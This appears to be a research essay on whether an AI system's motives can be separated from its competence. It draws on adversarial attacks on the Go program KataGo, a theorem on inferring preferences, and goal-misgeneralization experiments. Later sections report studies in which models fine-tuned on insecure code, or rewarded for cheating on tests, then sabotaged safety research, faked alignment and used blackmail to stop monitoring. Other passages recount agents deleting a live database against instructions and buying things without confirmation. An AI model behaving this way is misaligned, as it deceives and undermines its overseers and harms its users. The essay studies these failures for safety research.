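The criticisms weaken the conclusions about motives more than the evidence about errors. The researchers and their critics agree that larger models make fewer errors, which is the most useful result for the argument from ordinary progress. But some of the remaining errors don't recur reliably, so a developer can test a system on a dangerous task, see it succeed, and still not know whether it will succeed next time.

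### Superhuman programs that lose to simple tricks

A system may also be reliable in ordinary use but fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Researchers call the ability to keep pursuing a goal well in such situations capability robustness. The board game Go is an unusually clear test of it, because the goal is to win and nobody doubts that the program is pursuing that goal.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an opponent by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than to play Go well. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo made ten million search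 steps before each move.

The opponent that beats the Go program KataGo loses to human amateurs. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions like these to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They measured search in "visits" and considered KataGo superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

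| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | Defeated the original attacker | A new attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | Won most games against every earlier attacker | The last attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | Lost only 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits | A retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits |

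The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. They also found it easy to defend against any one attack once they knew about it, and suggested that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The collection would have to be very varied. KataGo's developer has pointed out that an enormous number of different fights can arise around a ring of stones, and a program that learns to handle some of them may still lose others that look much the same to a person.

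These results show that a program can be far better than any human on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. General progress didn't remove the weakness, and defences aimed directly at it only partly succeeded. The results are from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how robust the latest systems are.

In many tasks, nobody sets out to find the worst possible input. A program that loses only to specially trained opponents, for example, may be safe enough for friendly games. But an AI agent that reads web pages and emails will encounter people who want to misuse it. It may also find bad inputs on its own, as A did when it searched through 1,000 plans for H.

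### Power and the size of mistakes

The premise that remaining errors are small matters most for Shah's case, since he argued that incompetence probably leads to small problems. Most of the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues mention were small. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. More seriously, a Replit assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions. People noticed what had happened in all three cases.

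But these systems had little power. In an online exchange, a researcher argued that making a well-meaning friend ten times more intelligent would probably do harm. People bungle many of their plans, and their mistakes tend to cancel out. A more capable person carries out more plans successfully, including mistaken ones. The researcher compared this with well-meaning rulers whose power enlarged their errors, citing Stalin's collectivization of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalization of industries.

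The other participant had expected to object that such rulers were not well-meaning, or had to use most of their power to keep it. The objection is strong, especially for Stalin, so the examples are poor evidence about what good motives can prevent. When asked why nobody reversed the policies sooner, the researcher said that the rulers and their successors still believed the good outweighed the harm, or could not easily discover the truth. This part of the comparison holds whatever the rulers' motives were, because a mistake can be corrected only if someone recognizes it and has the power to reverse it.

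**Example – a hundred towns**

A hundred towns each decide how to store their grain, and each has a 10% chance of choosing badly. On average, ten towns lose their grain in a year, and the others can help them. If the towns' mistakes are independent, there is practically no chance that all of them lose it at once.

A single well-meaning planner then takes over the decision for every town, with only a 1% chance each year of choosing badly. The average loss falls to one town a year, but there is now a 1% chance each year that every town loses its grain and nobody can help. Over 50 years, the chance of this happening at least once is about 39%.

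Both sides of the exchange can find support in the planner's case. The defender of well-meaning AI accepted that a superintelligent system could make a harmful mistake, but thought it unlikely to make one that ended humanity's prospects and expected it to do more good than harm overall. The planner does more good than harm on average, but its rare mistakes are much larger than any the towns used to make.

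The same thing can happen without a planner if every town uses a copy of the same AI model. If the copies' errors are mostly bias, they may all make the same mistake at once. Errors that are mostly variance make a single system harder to trust, but they would be an advantage here because different towns would go wrong at different times.

The best defence of the claim that errors stay small is that a well-meaning system becomes more careful as it gains power, but this care depends on the system estimating its own chance of error accurately. Suppose a planner's mistake would lose 1,000 units of value and a check would lose 5. If the chance of error is 1%, the expected loss is 10, so under the rule for asking the planner should check. If the planner wrongly puts that chance at 0.1%, it calculates an expected loss of only 1 and goes ahead without checking.

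Good motives therefore limit the damage only if the system can tell when it might be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models judged their average success better, but on GAIA had not clearly improved at picking out their failures. The claim about small errors is reasonable for systems whose actions people can check and reverse, but it gets weaker as systems make larger decisions that are harder to undo.

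### Foresight and judgement

The researcher who mentioned the rulers doubted that greater intelligence would improve a person's ability to foresee consequences enough to offset their greater power to act. Wei Dai's worry about value corruption is based on a similar gap between power and understanding.

One reason to expect such a gap is that some abilities are easier to train than others. A developer can find out in seconds whether a program passes its tests and then train a model on the result, but it may take decades to find out whether a change to a pension system was wise. For moral questions, people may never agree on the right answer, so a developer has no obvious score to improve. Hägele and colleagues met a version of this problem, since they could measure bias only on tasks with a definite target.

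The best reply is that these abilities are connected. A model that knows more history and understands people better should also be better at predicting how a policy could go wrong. A well-meaning system could use its general ability to improve its foresight and expand its role gradually in the meantime, as Shah suggested. This would narrow the gap, but a company paying for quick results may not allow it.

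Commercial pressure will probably keep removing the frequent errors that customers notice, and larger models will probably keep making fewer errors overall. That leaves safety researchers with rare failures, inputs chosen to cause trouble, and judgements that nobody can score quickly. They could still give motives more of their time if even fewer people are working on those. But they can't assume that developers will find the remaining weaknesses unaided. KataGo's developer began training it against the ring trick only after outside researchers had discovered the trick.

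## Whether behaviour alone can reveal motive

When KataGo loses a ring of stones, people assume that it was trying to win and blundered. Its moves would have been the same if it had wanted to lose the ring and had done so skilfully. People reject the second explanation because KataGo's developer trained it to win, not because the moves rule it out. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that no amount of data of this kind could distinguish between the explanations.

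### One apple

Suppose system K can take an apple or an orange, and it takes the apple. There are at least three explanations:

- K wants the apple and chooses well.
- K wants the orange and chooses perversely, always taking what it wants less.
- K wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, such as taking the fruit on the left.

Without the fixed rule, if an observer thinks that K is equally likely to want either fruit and 90% likely to choose well, seeing K take the apple should make them 90% sure that K wants apples. That figure comes entirely from the assumption about how K chooses. If the observer instead thought K was 90% likely to choose the wrong fruit, seeing K take the apple would make them 90% sure that K wants oranges.

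Watching for longer helps only with some kinds of error. If K slips at random one time in ten, seeing it choose five apples in a row raises the first observer's confidence to 99.998%. But if the 10% is the chance that K *always* chooses perversely, the observer's confidence stays at 90% however many apples K chooses.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated the problem in general form. They describe an agent by two things. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into conduct, and it includes all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The result is the policy π, a complete list of what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if

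p(R) = π

The observer in their model already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, infinitely many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same policy, so even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour cannot rule out any goal.

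We can count the pairs in K's case if we assume that K wants the apple, the orange, or nothing at all. A planner names a fruit for each of these three goals, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 3 × 8 = 24 pairs. Seeing K take the apple eliminates half of the pairs but leaves four possible planners for each goal.

A machine that tries to serve K therefore runs a large risk. Suppose it must give K one of the fruits, and the one K wants is worth 1 to K and the other −1. If the machine simply picks a fruit, K could end up 2 worse off than with the right one. Tossing a coin has an expected loss of 1 whichever fruit K wants, and no strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

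### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The perverse K seems far-fetched, and scientists normally use Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, to dismiss far-fetched explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
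2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a pair with no sensible goal. For example, the agent wants nothing and its planner simply outputs the policy. Or the agent gets a reward for doing whatever the policy does, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward. A third pair reverses both signs in the second.
3. These odd pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
4. Now take the pair that people would consider correct, and reverse both parts, as one can reverse both signs in Boltzmann rationality. The behaviour stays the same, and the reversal takes only a short instruction, so the new pair is about as simple as the correct one.

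If the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long and each instruction takes 100 bits, every pair that fits is at least 999,900 bits long, and the odd pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long.

The first three steps don't prove that the razor selects an odd pair. The correct pair might still be the simplest by a small margin, which can be enough. In the usual mathematical version of the razor, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its probability, so a theory ten bits shorter than its rival is about 1,000 times as probable.

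Armstrong and Mindermann think the correct pair is much longer, because it has to contain facts about human error that the behaviour doesn't settle. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct pair has to specify how much of the price someone would pay for chocolate is due to bias and how much is due to liking chocolate. Answers to such questions differ across cultures, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions. This is good reason to think the correct pair is complicated, but weaker reason to think it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, which may also be very long. Armstrong and Mindermann call this second claim a conjecture.

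The fourth step, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, shows that simplicity gives no principled reason to prefer a goal to its exact opposite. Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, but only if they already knew which pair was correct.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the first odd pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each odd pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the first odd pair in some situations and the second in others could still meet that requirement.

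*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, points out that if two theories in physics always make the same predictions, physicists can use either. But the choice matters with preferences, because a machine that tries to satisfy R will do the opposite of one that tries to satisfy −R.

### What "perfect" inference would recover

Some alignment researchers define a system's goal entirely by its behaviour. They call this goal the behavioural objective: the goal the system appears to pursue, or more exactly the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from everything it does. The theorem shows that this definition is incomplete, because even with perfect data, inverse reinforcement learning can recover a goal only after someone has specified how goals lead to behaviour.

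The choice of planner then determines what counts as motive and what counts as competence. If the assistant deletes all the files to clean up a desktop, then under one planner it wants a tidy desktop and is bad at tidying, while under another it wants an empty desktop and is very good at getting one.

At one extreme, an observer could assume that every system is perfectly competent at whatever it does, which rules out honest mistakes. At the other, they could assume that a system's planner ignores its goal. They could then attribute any goal to the system, including its operator's wishes, and count every disaster as an honest mistake. Vanessa Kosoy's machine with a symbol for "true reward" is an example of this second case, and the theorem supports her suspicion that intent alignment depends on how we interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

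### Christiano on human error

The same problem arises when a machine tries to learn what people want. Christiano described a deliberately easy version of this task, in which the machine has unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this version was far from solved.

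Christiano's reason was that the machine still needs a model of human mistakes. It can't get one just by predicting people more accurately, because a perfect prediction includes the mistakes. The model of error determines what the machine leaves out, so in his words it "isn't an afterthought". He doubted that writing such a model would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

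*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most of us would say that the student underestimated the work. A machine that instead assumes people overvalue immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

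Christiano expected simple error models to work in narrow domains such as driving, but not in designing a city or running a company. The successes so far fit that expectation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve route quality by 16–24%. Most people driving to work know roughly what they want and how to get there, so it does little harm to assume their choices are nearly rational.

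### Assumptions about rationality

Most methods get around the theorem by assuming that the agent chooses nearly as well as possible. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, still relies on approximately optimal players. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how far this assumption can be relaxed. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around a grid with rewards and penalties on some squares. Some agents chose perfectly, some planned only a few steps ahead, some were overconfident, and half of the twelve kinds also had random noise in their choices. A neural network then tried to infer each agent's goal. The researchers measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goal.

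| What the method assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent always chooses the best action | 67% |
| The agent chooses better actions more often | 80% |
| The agent's goals are known for some tasks, and it plans the same way in others | 90% |
| The agent plans the same way in every task and is close to optimal | 86% |
| The agent plans the same way in every task | 3% |

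In the last three rows, the network learned how the agent planned instead of being told. Assuming only that the agent plans consistently revealed almost nothing about what the agent wanted, because an agent that consistently minimizes −R behaves just like one that maximizes R. Yet this method predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming the agent was near-optimal.

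These were simple simulations, and real people may well plan differently in different kinds of task. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper on the effects of bias, finds that wrongly assuming an agent is rational can leave an observer with a worse estimate of its preferences than they started with. It also finds that an observer who models a bias correctly can learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one. For instance, someone who always picks the fruit they prefer reveals only which one they prefer. If they pick the other fruit by mistake more often when the two are close in value to them, their mistakes also show how strong the preference is.

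No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong inferred goal or a very wrong one. It gives mathematical conditions on how far an agent may depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

### Changing the situation

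Even a perfectly rational agent leaves some ambiguity about its goal. Suppose K fetches apples from a shop and gets a reward of 1 for bringing them home. Now add a bonus of 5 for entering the shop and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. As long as K always has to come home, the two cancel out and K behaves exactly as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule. For a near-rational agent in a fixed environment, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ by

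Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and Φ is any bounded function that assigns a number to each situation. E is the expected value, and β is the weight the agent gives the next step relative to the current one. More data from the same environment cannot remove this ambiguity.

A new environment can reveal which motive K has. If K is allowed to end its day in the shop, a K with the bonus will stay there and keep the 5, while a K that wants only apples at home will come back. Skalse and Abate note that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for this kind of near-rational agent.

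But the experiment works only if K is also competent in the new environment. A K that stays in the shop might want the bonus, or it might want to bring the apples home but have failed to find the door. The same two kinds of explanation fit the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Most researchers conclude that it had learned to head for the end of the level, but it could have wanted the coin and been unable to recognize one anywhere else. Further tests, such as checking whether the agent steers around other objects of the same size, can make the second explanation less plausible. They can't rule it out, because Armstrong and Mindermann's planner may behave differently in every situation.

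An agent's beliefs are a third unknown, alongside its goals and skill. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a theorem about inferring beliefs when the observer already knows the goal. If the agent also copes well with many changes to its surroundings, its choices reveal the model of cause and effect it acts on. An observer can therefore learn about an agent's goals, beliefs or skill from its behaviour, but only by making assumptions about the other two.

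### Looking inside and looking at training

**Example – Alice's call**

Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls.

She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want to attract Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

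Armstrong and Mindermann use this example to show that an agent's internal workings can reveal a motive that its action doesn't. If Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, she wants Bob to win. This inference depends on the program's variables meaning what their names suggest. The variables in a neural network aren't labelled, so researchers must first establish what they mean, which requires further assumptions.

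Knowing how a system came about also helps, but less directly, because a system's motives can differ from its training objective, just as people want things other than reproductive success. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same score throughout training. A perverse K would also score as well as a sensible one, since both do the same things. To rule out the perverse K, developers need reason to think that training rarely builds a mind that wants one thing and reliably does the opposite. That seems very plausible, but it is a claim about how training works, and K's choices are not evidence for it.

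### Whether the division survives

The theorem limits what behaviour can prove, but it doesn't show that motive and competence are the same. The two Alices make the same call but have different goals, and they would behave differently if their abilities changed. If engineers removed the errors from every version of K, the K that wanted apples would keep taking them, while the perverse K would switch to oranges. Anyone who plans to secure a system's motives first and add competence later, as Rohin Shah hoped to, therefore needs to know which K they have, even if the two have behaved identically so far.

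People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. If those assumptions also suit an AI system, Shah's confidence that one can usually tell whether a system is aligned is more reasonable than the theorem suggests.

The assumptions we use to infer people's motives from their behaviour may not suit AI systems well. If a person who played Go better than any champion lost a ring of stones to a threat that an amateur could see, we would suspect them of losing on purpose, because human players that strong don't overlook such threats. The Go program KataGo plays at that level and lost a ring of stones this way by mistake.

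## Whether motive and competence are separate inside trained networks

A Go program relies on a neural network, a large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights together to improve the program's results. The developer doesn't first give the program a wish to win and then add skill, or set aside some weights for its aims and others for its skill. If motive and competence are mixed in the same weights, Rohin Shah's plan to secure motives first may not work.

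Watching how a finished system behaves can't show whether its motive and competence are separate, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. But researchers can change how they train a network and see whether its aims change while its skill stays the same. They can also measure and alter the activity inside it.

### Failures that shrink together

Shah himself doubts that there is a clear line between failures of skill and failures of goal. He expects performance in unfamiliar situations to improve smoothly as developers add data, computing power and model size. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, he had said that probably all systems based on deep learning were too weak for anyone to talk coherently about their motivation.

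**Example – the top shelf**

Developers train a shopping robot to fetch oranges in shops where the oranges are always on the top shelf. In a new shop the apples are on the top shelf, and the robot brings apples. It may want oranges but be bad at recognizing them on any other shelf, or it may want whatever is on the top shelf.

The developers add training shops where the oranges are on other shelves. The robot's success rate in new shops rises from 20% to 60% and then 95%. The developers can't point to a stage at which its skill was complete and only its goal was still wrong.

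Shah therefore prefers a division that doesn't require finding an objective inside the network. Developers would first get the behaviour they want in training, and then make sure the system never behaves catastrophically on any input.

His objection is strongest if the same training fixes both kinds of failure. In the example, it doesn't quite do that. Training in a million more shops with oranges on the top shelf would make the robot better at walking and reaching, but it would still bring apples whenever they were on that shelf.

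### Soares's objection to "misgeneralization"

Researchers use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Shah proposed the term, despite doubting that there is a sharp line between motive and competence. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to it in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He describes two AI systems that both tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training.

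The first system cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it shuts everyone in a separate cell and gives them large doses of opiates. The second never cared about happiness and had other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance in training in a way that produced pleasant behaviour. When it becomes more powerful, those goals no longer balance in that way, and it spends its resources on other things.

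Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both systems, but especially for the second, which had no concept of happiness to extend wrongly. Like Christiano, he uses contraception as an example. People never wished for reproductive fitness, so using contraception isn't a misapplication of that wish.

Soares also worries that the word makes the problem sound like a lack of skill. People may expect a cleverer system to stop making the mistake because it will understand what we mean by happiness. He agrees that it probably will, but the difficulty is getting it to care about what it understands, and better understanding doesn't guarantee that.

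Some readers defended the term. One said that "generalization" only means that a system learns in some situations and acts in others, and that "mis" means the result isn't what the programmer intended. Another suggested "malgeneralization", which doesn't imply that there is one natural, correct way to generalize. A co-author of the CoinRun study replied that only the second system fits the definition. If developers reward a system for making people happy and it does so with drugs, it still scores well on the training objective, so the fault is in the objective.

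The second system is harder to divide into motive and competence, although both systems have the wrong goal. Suppose its only goal is to get memory, and while it is weak it can do so only by pleasing people. It will stop pleasing them once it can seize memory for itself. Its motive will then seem to an observer to have changed, even though only its competence has.

### Systems with more than one motive

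Wei Dai described a system in which even the builders would struggle to say whose motive counts. In his example, an imitation of a human who wants to help H can consult an oracle, a superhuman system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that starts the oracle working towards a destructive end, and the world is destroyed.

Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation didn't want the disaster and hadn't foreseen it. Dai replied that once the oracle started working on the question, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. He also imagined researchers working out in advance which questions were safe to ask, and thought it would be very odd if their work didn't count towards making the system intent-aligned.

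Shah then explained that he had been thinking of the imitation alone. He wouldn't apply ideas about single agents to the combined system. If pressed, he would say the combined system failed on motive, mostly because it had no single motive. Dai objected that this seemed to exclude one of Christiano's own proposals, which aims to approximate a human who can consult many copies of themselves.

Christiano answered that if "trying" is a useful idea, it applies to a system of many agents just as well as to one. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when it receives dangerous questions, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask them. If the parts of a system have settled on a compromise, the system is trying to do one thing. A less coherent system may be trying to do several things. For such cases he suggested a stricter definition, that A is aligned with H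 if everything A is trying to do is what H wants. Shah said he roughly agreed.

This gives an answer for Dai's example, but it makes alignment a property of a system in a particular situation. Dai asked when anyone could then call the system itself aligned, and suggested it might be when people can reasonably expect to keep it out of situations where its alignment fails. The same question arises for a single network if its aims depend on the situation.

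### The agent that ran past the coin

The first experiments on goal misgeneralization used small networks that play video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) wanted to show that a system can fail in a new situation either by losing its skill or by keeping the skill and pursuing the wrong goal.

In their best-known experiment, an agent playing CoinRun got a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin away from its usual place by the wall at the right-hand end, the agent generally ignored it but still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the end.

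A program generates the levels, and their variety taught the agent to deal with new obstacles but not to look for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it in the tests. Raising that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

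These results partly support Shah, because the goal improved gradually as the training data improved. But the developers had to add a particular kind of variety to the data. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right, still learned the wrong goal. A second agent in the same paper, which used a different algorithm, learned to go for the coin after further training on levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward information there.

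Langosco and colleagues also proposed a calculation to distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal. It compares two explanations of the path a system takes. Either the system is an agent heading for some goal, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule without any goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here τ is the path, R is a possible goal, and η(R) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. The sum covers every goal considered, and a similar sum over fixed rules gives p_dev(τ). If p_agt is larger than p_dev on average but the reward is low, the system has misgeneralized its goal.

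**Example – six moves**

A system on a grid takes the shortest route to a corner square in six moves, each up, down, left or right. Its goal could have been any of 20 squares, all equally likely.

Suppose an agent moves towards its goal 90% of the time. An agent whose goal was the corner would take this six-step route with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The corner is only one of 20 equally likely goals, so the probability that an agent would take this route to the corner is about 53% divided by 20, or 2.7%. A device that moves at random in four directions would take the same route with probability (1/4)⁶, or about 0.02%. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, the system is now about 99% likely to be an agent.

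If it had instead bumped into a wall six times, which doesn't help it reach any goal, the device would be by far the better explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tried their full calculation on a simple grid. It gave a probability of over 99.9% that a system was an agent if the system either went to where the goal used to be or found the goal in its new place. For a system that got stuck, the probability was 7%. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. Like every method of inferring goals, it also has to assume something about how goals lead to actions.

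The CoinRun experiment is good evidence that an agent can keep its skill when it loses its goal, but this agent didn't have one well-defined goal. It had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward to expect. When the researchers tested the critic on 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through it and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

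So the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, even though the same reward had trained them both. We can still describe the agent's behaviour with a single goal, moving right, because only the actor chose the moves. But that description doesn't establish whether a habit of moving right is a motive.

### Models trained on insecure code

Language models provide evidence about something closer to character. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. In each example, the user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied flawed code without warning the user about the flaws. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice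 in conversations unrelated to code.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They measured it mainly with eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, and 20% of the answers were misaligned. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

They also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user wants flawed code for teaching, nothing about the assistant's reply implies bad intentions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the models trained on teaching requests still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. The two groups therefore programmed in much the same way but behaved very differently elsewhere, as one would expect if motive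 were separable from competence.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching version is less harmless than it looked. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching requests almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so 7.1% of the time when the questions were worded like those requests. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

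They found larger effects when they mixed bad examples with good ones. In one test, they trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness stayed about the same. In another test, 20% of the training data was insecure code. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary conversation and 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers as Python code.

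The model seems to keep its general knowledge while its behaviour changes with the context. This favours the view that motive is separable from competence but varies between situations, as in Christiano's account of the human with the oracle. A developer could therefore run the usual tests and wrongly conclude that the model's motives were good in general.

Two other studies differ on how common emergent misalignment is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it tested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models twice each and found the effect both times in only two, each with more than 200 billion weights. Size may explain much of the disagreement, because the two open models in the first study were also that large.

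Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training, to see whether it learned the task before its character changed.

| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Models with significant misalignment | Both runs in 2 of 12 models, one run in 3 others | All 12 models |
| When misalignment appeared | After the model had learned 93% of the task, on average | After 39% of training progress, on average |
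| Could stopping early avoid it while keeping at least 90% of the task? | Yes, in 5 of 7 affected runs | Never |

When a model was trained on insecure code, a developer could usually stop after it had learned the skill and before its character changed much. With reckless medical advice, skill and character changed together. Schreiber and Goldstein note that reckless advice to patients already resembles the harmful conduct their test measured, whereas insecure code doesn't. The code results suggest that motive can be separated from competence, while the medical results suggest the two are hard to separate, so the answer depends partly on which skill a developer is teaching. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were affected more, which counts against treating motive as independent of capability.

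### Describing cheating as acceptable

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar result for reward hacking. Its researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on programming tasks where the model could cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, models still learned to cheat but didn't develop the other misconduct.

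Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then scored its misconduct in other situations on a scale from 0 to 1. In one situation it could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

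Models that learned to cheat without the inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those that learned to cheat with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. This is stronger evidence for a separable motive than CoinRun provides, because both groups had learned to cheat but only one behaved worse elsewhere.

Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny also tried to change its view of cheating by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had not been trained on the documents.

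They suggest that the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad conduct, and that such an association is hard to override. Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions that the model had not associated with it, and these did affect its later behaviour as planned. The documents about finding weaknesses also made the model learn to cheat faster, partly because they contained facts about how to do it. An attempt to change only the model's attitude therefore changed its skill too, which suggests that motive and competence are linked inside the network.

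The inoculation result is in doubt. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from the prompt in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt may leave bad behaviour in place in particular situations. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest help with everything else. When given the same prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers on other subjects 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's.

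This experiment used examples instead of rewards, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models have the same weakness. If they do, the prompt affects when the bad motive operates but doesn't fully remove it.

### Directions that track character

A more direct approach is to look for character in the network's activity. As a model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that a particular pattern of change in these numbers goes with a particular trait, and they call the pattern a persona vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives the usual calculation, in a study of altruism in a small model:

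x = (1/n) Σ (P − N)

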